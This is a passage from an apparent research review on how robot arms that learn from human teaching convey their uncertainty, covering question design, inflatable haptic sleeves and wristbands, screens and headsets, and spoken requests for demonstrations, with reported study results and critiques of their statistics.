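The tests on individual preferences also use 20 scores per method from only 10 people, and treat the two methods as if different people had used them. This matters less here because the differences for the shelf and the position would remain significant with 10 scores per method and the same averages and standard deviations.

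### What confused the participants

Some participants in these studies said they did not know which part of a question to focus on. For example, a robot unsure about both height and stacking might show one motion that stacks the dishes but carries them at the wrong height, and another that carries them at the right height but does not stack them. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose based on the preference that mattered more to them.

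This seems to conflict with the online follow-up, in which varying two preferences at once did no obvious harm. But the participants in that survey never had to choose between the motions. Habibian and his co-authors suggest that a question can vary several features when it is meant to show what the robot has learned, but should vary only one when the robot needs a useful answer. They left this idea for future work. It would be hard to apply to the combined method, which uses the same question for both purposes.

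Merker and colleagues tested a different remedy, a sentence that names the feature the robot is unsure about. Their 12 participants answered questions about a simulated robot carrying a mug of coffee, and saw the sentence in half of the conditions. With the sentence, participants found the questions easier to answer (p = .002) and their purpose clearer (p = .026), and the robot learned the reward more accurately.

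However, participants did not clearly prefer having the explanatory sentence. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. In some simulations, the explanations also became less helpful as the questions continued, because answers about a single feature do not teach the robot how to weigh it against the rest.

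## Do touch, screens or words tell a teacher more than the robot's movements?

Added signals can convey a robot's uncertainty more directly than its movements, but they take some of the teacher's attention. Habibian and his co-authors tested touch displays, screens and a headset with people teaching robot arms by hand. The signals generally helped, but how much they helped depended largely on where people had to look or reach for them.

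### A display wrapped around the arm

In kinesthetic teaching, the person's hands are already on the robot. *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) uses this contact to tell the person how sure the robot is. Part of the arm is wrapped in a plastic sleeve, heat-sealed into a grid of small square pouches, which inflates when the robot is unsure what to do. The person feels the sleeve swell under their fingers without having to look away from the task or wear a device.

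Unlike the robot that asks questions, the robot in these studies imitates demonstrations to learn a policy, which maps each situation directly to an action. A single policy always produces an action, even in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, so the robot trains several policies on the same demonstrations and compares them. Losey explains that the sleeve deflates when the policies produce similar actions and inflates when their actions diverge.

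Suppose the demonstrations show how to pick up a ball but not how to close the drawer beside it. Every policy has to reproduce the same movement near the ball, so they agree there. Nothing forces them to agree at the drawer, where one might push and another might reach past it. In the experiments, the pressure rose in a straight line with the robot's uncertainty $u$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{pressure} = 1 + 2u \ \text{ pounds per square inch (psi)}.$$

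Policies can agree and still be wrong. If a person puts the ball in the wrong basket in every demonstration, all the policies will copy the mistake and the sleeve will stay soft. A teacher can therefore use the display to find where the robot needs more demonstrations, but not to check whether it has learned the right thing.

An earlier paper without Habibian, *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues, 2021), measured how small a change in pressure people can feel. Ten people felt two pressures in turn, without seeing or hearing the sleeve, and said which was higher. One of the two was always 2 psi. Participants needed an average difference of about 0.23 psi to be right three times out of four. The Weber fraction, the smallest noticeable change as a share of the starting level, was therefore 11.4 percent. On the scale above,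 a typical person could just tell 50 percent uncertainty from about 61 percent.

These people were sitting still and could take as long as they liked. In a follow-up with nine people, the average Weber fraction was 15.5 percent, and each comparison took about 25 seconds. A teacher guiding a robot arm through a task doesn't have that long and probably notices only larger changes, but that may be enough to tell an inflated sleeve from a soft one.

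### Teaching with the sleeve

For the 2021 paper, another 10 people taught a robot arm three tidying tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a ball in a basket. The researchers had trained the robot on expert demonstrations with either the first or the last part of the task cut out, so they knew where it would be unsure. Each person guided the arm through the whole task once to find where the robot was unsure, then demonstrated only that part again. They learned how unsure the robot was from a percentage on a screen, from the sleeve around the arm, or from a similar inflatable display lying flat on the table.

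With the sleeve, people spent less time on the second demonstration than with the flat display or the screen, and the robot's uncertainty fell the most (p < .05). People also found the right part more accurately with the sleeve than with the flat display, but not significantly more accurately than with the screen (p = .287). Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues suggest that people gave worse demonstrations with the screen because they kept pausing to look up, and the pauses became part of the demonstration.

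The flat display gave the same information as the sleeve, also through touch, but people had to take a hand off the arm to feel it. Its poorer results suggest that the sleeve's advantage came largely from its position on the arm.

The study had two weaknesses. The researchers measured how much more confident the robot became, which does not show that it performed the task better. Some participants also assumed that a robot could not be confused at the start of a task, which may have made them doubt a correct signal.

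A single pressure can show people that the robot is unsure, but not what it is unsure about. In the later paper, which Habibian co-wrote, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues used three separate pressures. They compared a compact layout, which put all three side by side, with a spread-out layout, which put each in a different place.

The researchers first tested both layouts off the robot, by asking 10 people which of three pressures was different. That pressure was 0.75 psi higher than the other two, about three times the smallest difference a typical person could feel, because the researchers wanted everyone to be able to do the task. People were right 94.5 percent of the time. They were more accurate with the spread-out layout than with the compact one (96.25 against 92.71 percent), but slower (15.1 against 12.1 seconds).

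The spread-out layout was worse for teaching. Twelve new people guided a smaller arm through a mock welding task, first without feedback and then with a screen and each of the two layouts. The robot signalled when they should concentrate on the tool's height, its angle or its distance from the table's edge. The compact layout repeated the same three pressures at three places along the arm, so people could feel all of them wherever they held it. With the spread-out layout, people had to keep moving their hands to find the signal, and their demonstrations improved less than with the compact one (p < .01). Eight people liked the compact layout best, four preferred the screen and nobody chose the spread-out layout.

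The compact layout's advantage over the screen was smaller. People's demonstrations improved about equally with both (p = .769). People taught faster with the compact layout, but the overall test for teaching time was borderline. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues report p < .05, although their F value of 3.423 corresponds to p = .051. Their general claim that the sleeve leads to better demonstrations than visual feedback therefore depends on the first teaching study.

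### Designing the signal and the learning together

Even the more complex version of the sleeve conveys only three pressures, while a learned policy may contain thousands of numbers. In their survey, published online in 2024 and in a journal issue in 2025, Habibian and colleagues argue that designers should develop a robot's learning together with its way of communicating. Researchers who try to explain what a robot has learned mostly rely on screens, without considering what other devices could do. Those who build touch displays and headsets know what people can perceive, but often design these devices for simpler messages, such as where a robot is heading.

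Habibian and his co-authors suggest that designers may need to start with the device, then have the robot summarize what it has learned in a form the device can convey. A screen can show every place a robot has learned to reach, while a wristband can do little more than warn that the robot is unsure.

They leave three questions open. The first is how a robot should turn its learning into signals, including unintentional ones, since a robot that needs less of a person's time also gives that person fewer chances to see what it has learned. The second is which devices suit which kinds of information, and they call for a standard set so researchers can compare methods. The third is how to measure people's understanding while they teach, because most studies rely on questionnaires afterwards.

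### The chair-assembly study

The survey includes an experiment in which 12 people taught a robot arm to attach legs to a chair. The robot had already learned the task roughly from a few expert examples. When it made a mistake, the person could stop the arm and move it to the right place, and the robot retrained its policies on the correction. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, and the robot started each one with the same incomplete training.

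In the first condition, people had only the robot's movements to go by. In the second, a screen showed a simulated arm and coloured spheres marking where the robot had learned to reach. A sphere was green if the policies agreed and red if they did not. In the third, a headset showed markers in the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband tightened when the robot neared a place it was unsure about.

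The p values in the table compare each display with movement alone.

| Result | Movement alone | Screen | Headset and wristband |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misread the robot's aim | 35% of the time | Never | Never |
| Robot's error in reaching and placing the legs | Largest | Smaller (p < .05) | Smallest (p < .001) |
| Ease of interpreting the robot | Lowest | Higher (p < .01) | Higher (p < .01) |
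| Trust in the robot | Lowest | Higher (p < .05) | No significant difference |
| Preference | Lowest | Highest (p < .05) | Higher (p < .05) |

When people misread the robot's aim, they taught it the wrong thing. In one case the robot was reaching for the leftmost leg, and the person, trying to correct it, moved the arm to the rightmost one. The robot's errors were also significantly smaller with the headset and wristband than with the screen (p < .001). People still liked the screen best, and several complained that the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. Habibian and colleagues do not report whether the difference in preference between the two displays was statistically significant.

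Both displays marked the place the robot was about to reach for, so people only had to see the marker to know which leg it was after. That clearly helps a teacher, but the displays' perfect record does not show that people understood what the robot had learned. Both displays also showed the robot's target and its confidence together, so the study does not show which of these helped. It also does not separate the headset's effect from the wristband's.

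The results of this study do not show a benefit to co-adaptation, in which the person and the robot adjust to each other, although the abstract of Habibian's dissertation lists it as a measured benefit along with better teaching and greater trust. Participants' answers to the two questions about adapting were too inconsistent to form a reliable scale, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .70). In the survey paper, Habibian and his co-authors claim only better teaching and greater trust for this experiment.

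The study also does not compare added signals with revealing questions. In the movement-only condition, the robot attempted the task without choosing motions that would show what it had learned. People might have misread it less often if it had chosen such motions.

### Asking for demonstrations in words

A robot can name what it is unsure about in a sentence, without special equipment. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use such sentences to request demonstrations. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating too hard on the cup to keep a steady distance from the laptop.

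They model this by giving each feature a number $\beta_i$ for how much attention the person paid to it. In the notation used earlier for rewards, the probability of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, f_i(\xi)\Big).$$

If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its $\beta_i$ is zero. The weight $\theta_i$ then has no effect on the probability, so the demonstrations contain no information about how much the person cares about the laptop.

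The robot finds neglected features by comparing how much each one varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the robot either pursues or ignores it. It then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It learns from all the demonstrations together, but relies mainly on the new ones for the named features and on the original ones for the rest.

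Merker and colleagues tested the sentences with 12 people who guided a real robot arm through a similar task. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: without any guidance, after performing the motion it currently rated best, or with a sentence naming the feature. The sentence always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find it.

Only the demonstrations that followed the sentence improved what the robot learned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward of the motions it chose rose by 0.021 on average, compared with falls of 0.018 without guidance and 0.016 after people had watched the robot. The improvement depended on a special weighting of the demonstrations. Without it, even those that followed the sentence lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly.

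The sentence still matters because this weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was concentrating on. The sentence directs the person's attention, so the robot can also use it to interpret what they do next.

Watching the robot sometimes misled people about what it needed. They reported concentrating only on other features in 9 of 24 cases after seeing its motion, compared with 4 of 24 without guidance and 1 of 24 with the sentence. As in the chair study, the robot had not chosen its motion to reveal what it was unsure about.

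Habibian's robot chooses its questions partly by predicting what a person will conclude from them. Merker and colleagues' robot estimates what the person paid attention to, but not what they believe about the robot. It names the features it is unsure about in a sentence that leaves out what it has learned about the others, so the sentence does not help a person spot something the robot has confidently got wrong. But the person can respond with a demonstration that targets those features, while someone answering Habibian's questions can only choose between the motions the robot offers.

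### When communicating is not worth the effort

In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2025), Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey warn that communication may not be worth the effort when there is little to gain or the signal is hard to understand.

In the chair study, a marker showing the robot's aim could help a lot because people misread the robot's movements about a third of the time. It would have added little if those movements had already made the aim obvious. Finding a signal can also interfere with teaching, as it did with the spread-out sleeve, though people could identify the sleeve's signals very accurately when they had nothing else to do.

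Even a plain sentence takes some effort to use. In the study by Merker and colleagues, five people preferred the sentence, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. The sentence did not significantly reduce their workload (p = .48). One person who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it.

Losey's laboratory tries to make signals easier to understand by adapting them to each person. Designers usually decide in advance what a signal means, for example that fast vibrations mean the robot is unsure how to grasp a mug. The laboratory's robots instead learn which signals to send by maximizing

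$$I(u_H; \theta \mid x) = H(u_H \mid x) - H(u_H \mid x, \theta),$$

where $u_H$ is the person's action, $x$ is the situation and $\theta$ now stands for the numbers that make up the robot's policy. This is the same kind of measure as the information gain used to choose questions, but here it captures how strongly the person's teaching depends on what the robot has learned. The idea is that people who understand the signals will teach differently when the robot has learned different things. The robot can use this measure without knowing what they want to teach it.

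But a consistent misunderstanding could score just as well. Suppose a person always teaches height when the robot is unsure about stacking, and stacking when it is unsure about height. Their teaching depends perfectly on what the robot has learned, but never addresses what it is unsure about. To detect this, the robot would also have to check whether its uncertainty falls after the person responds.
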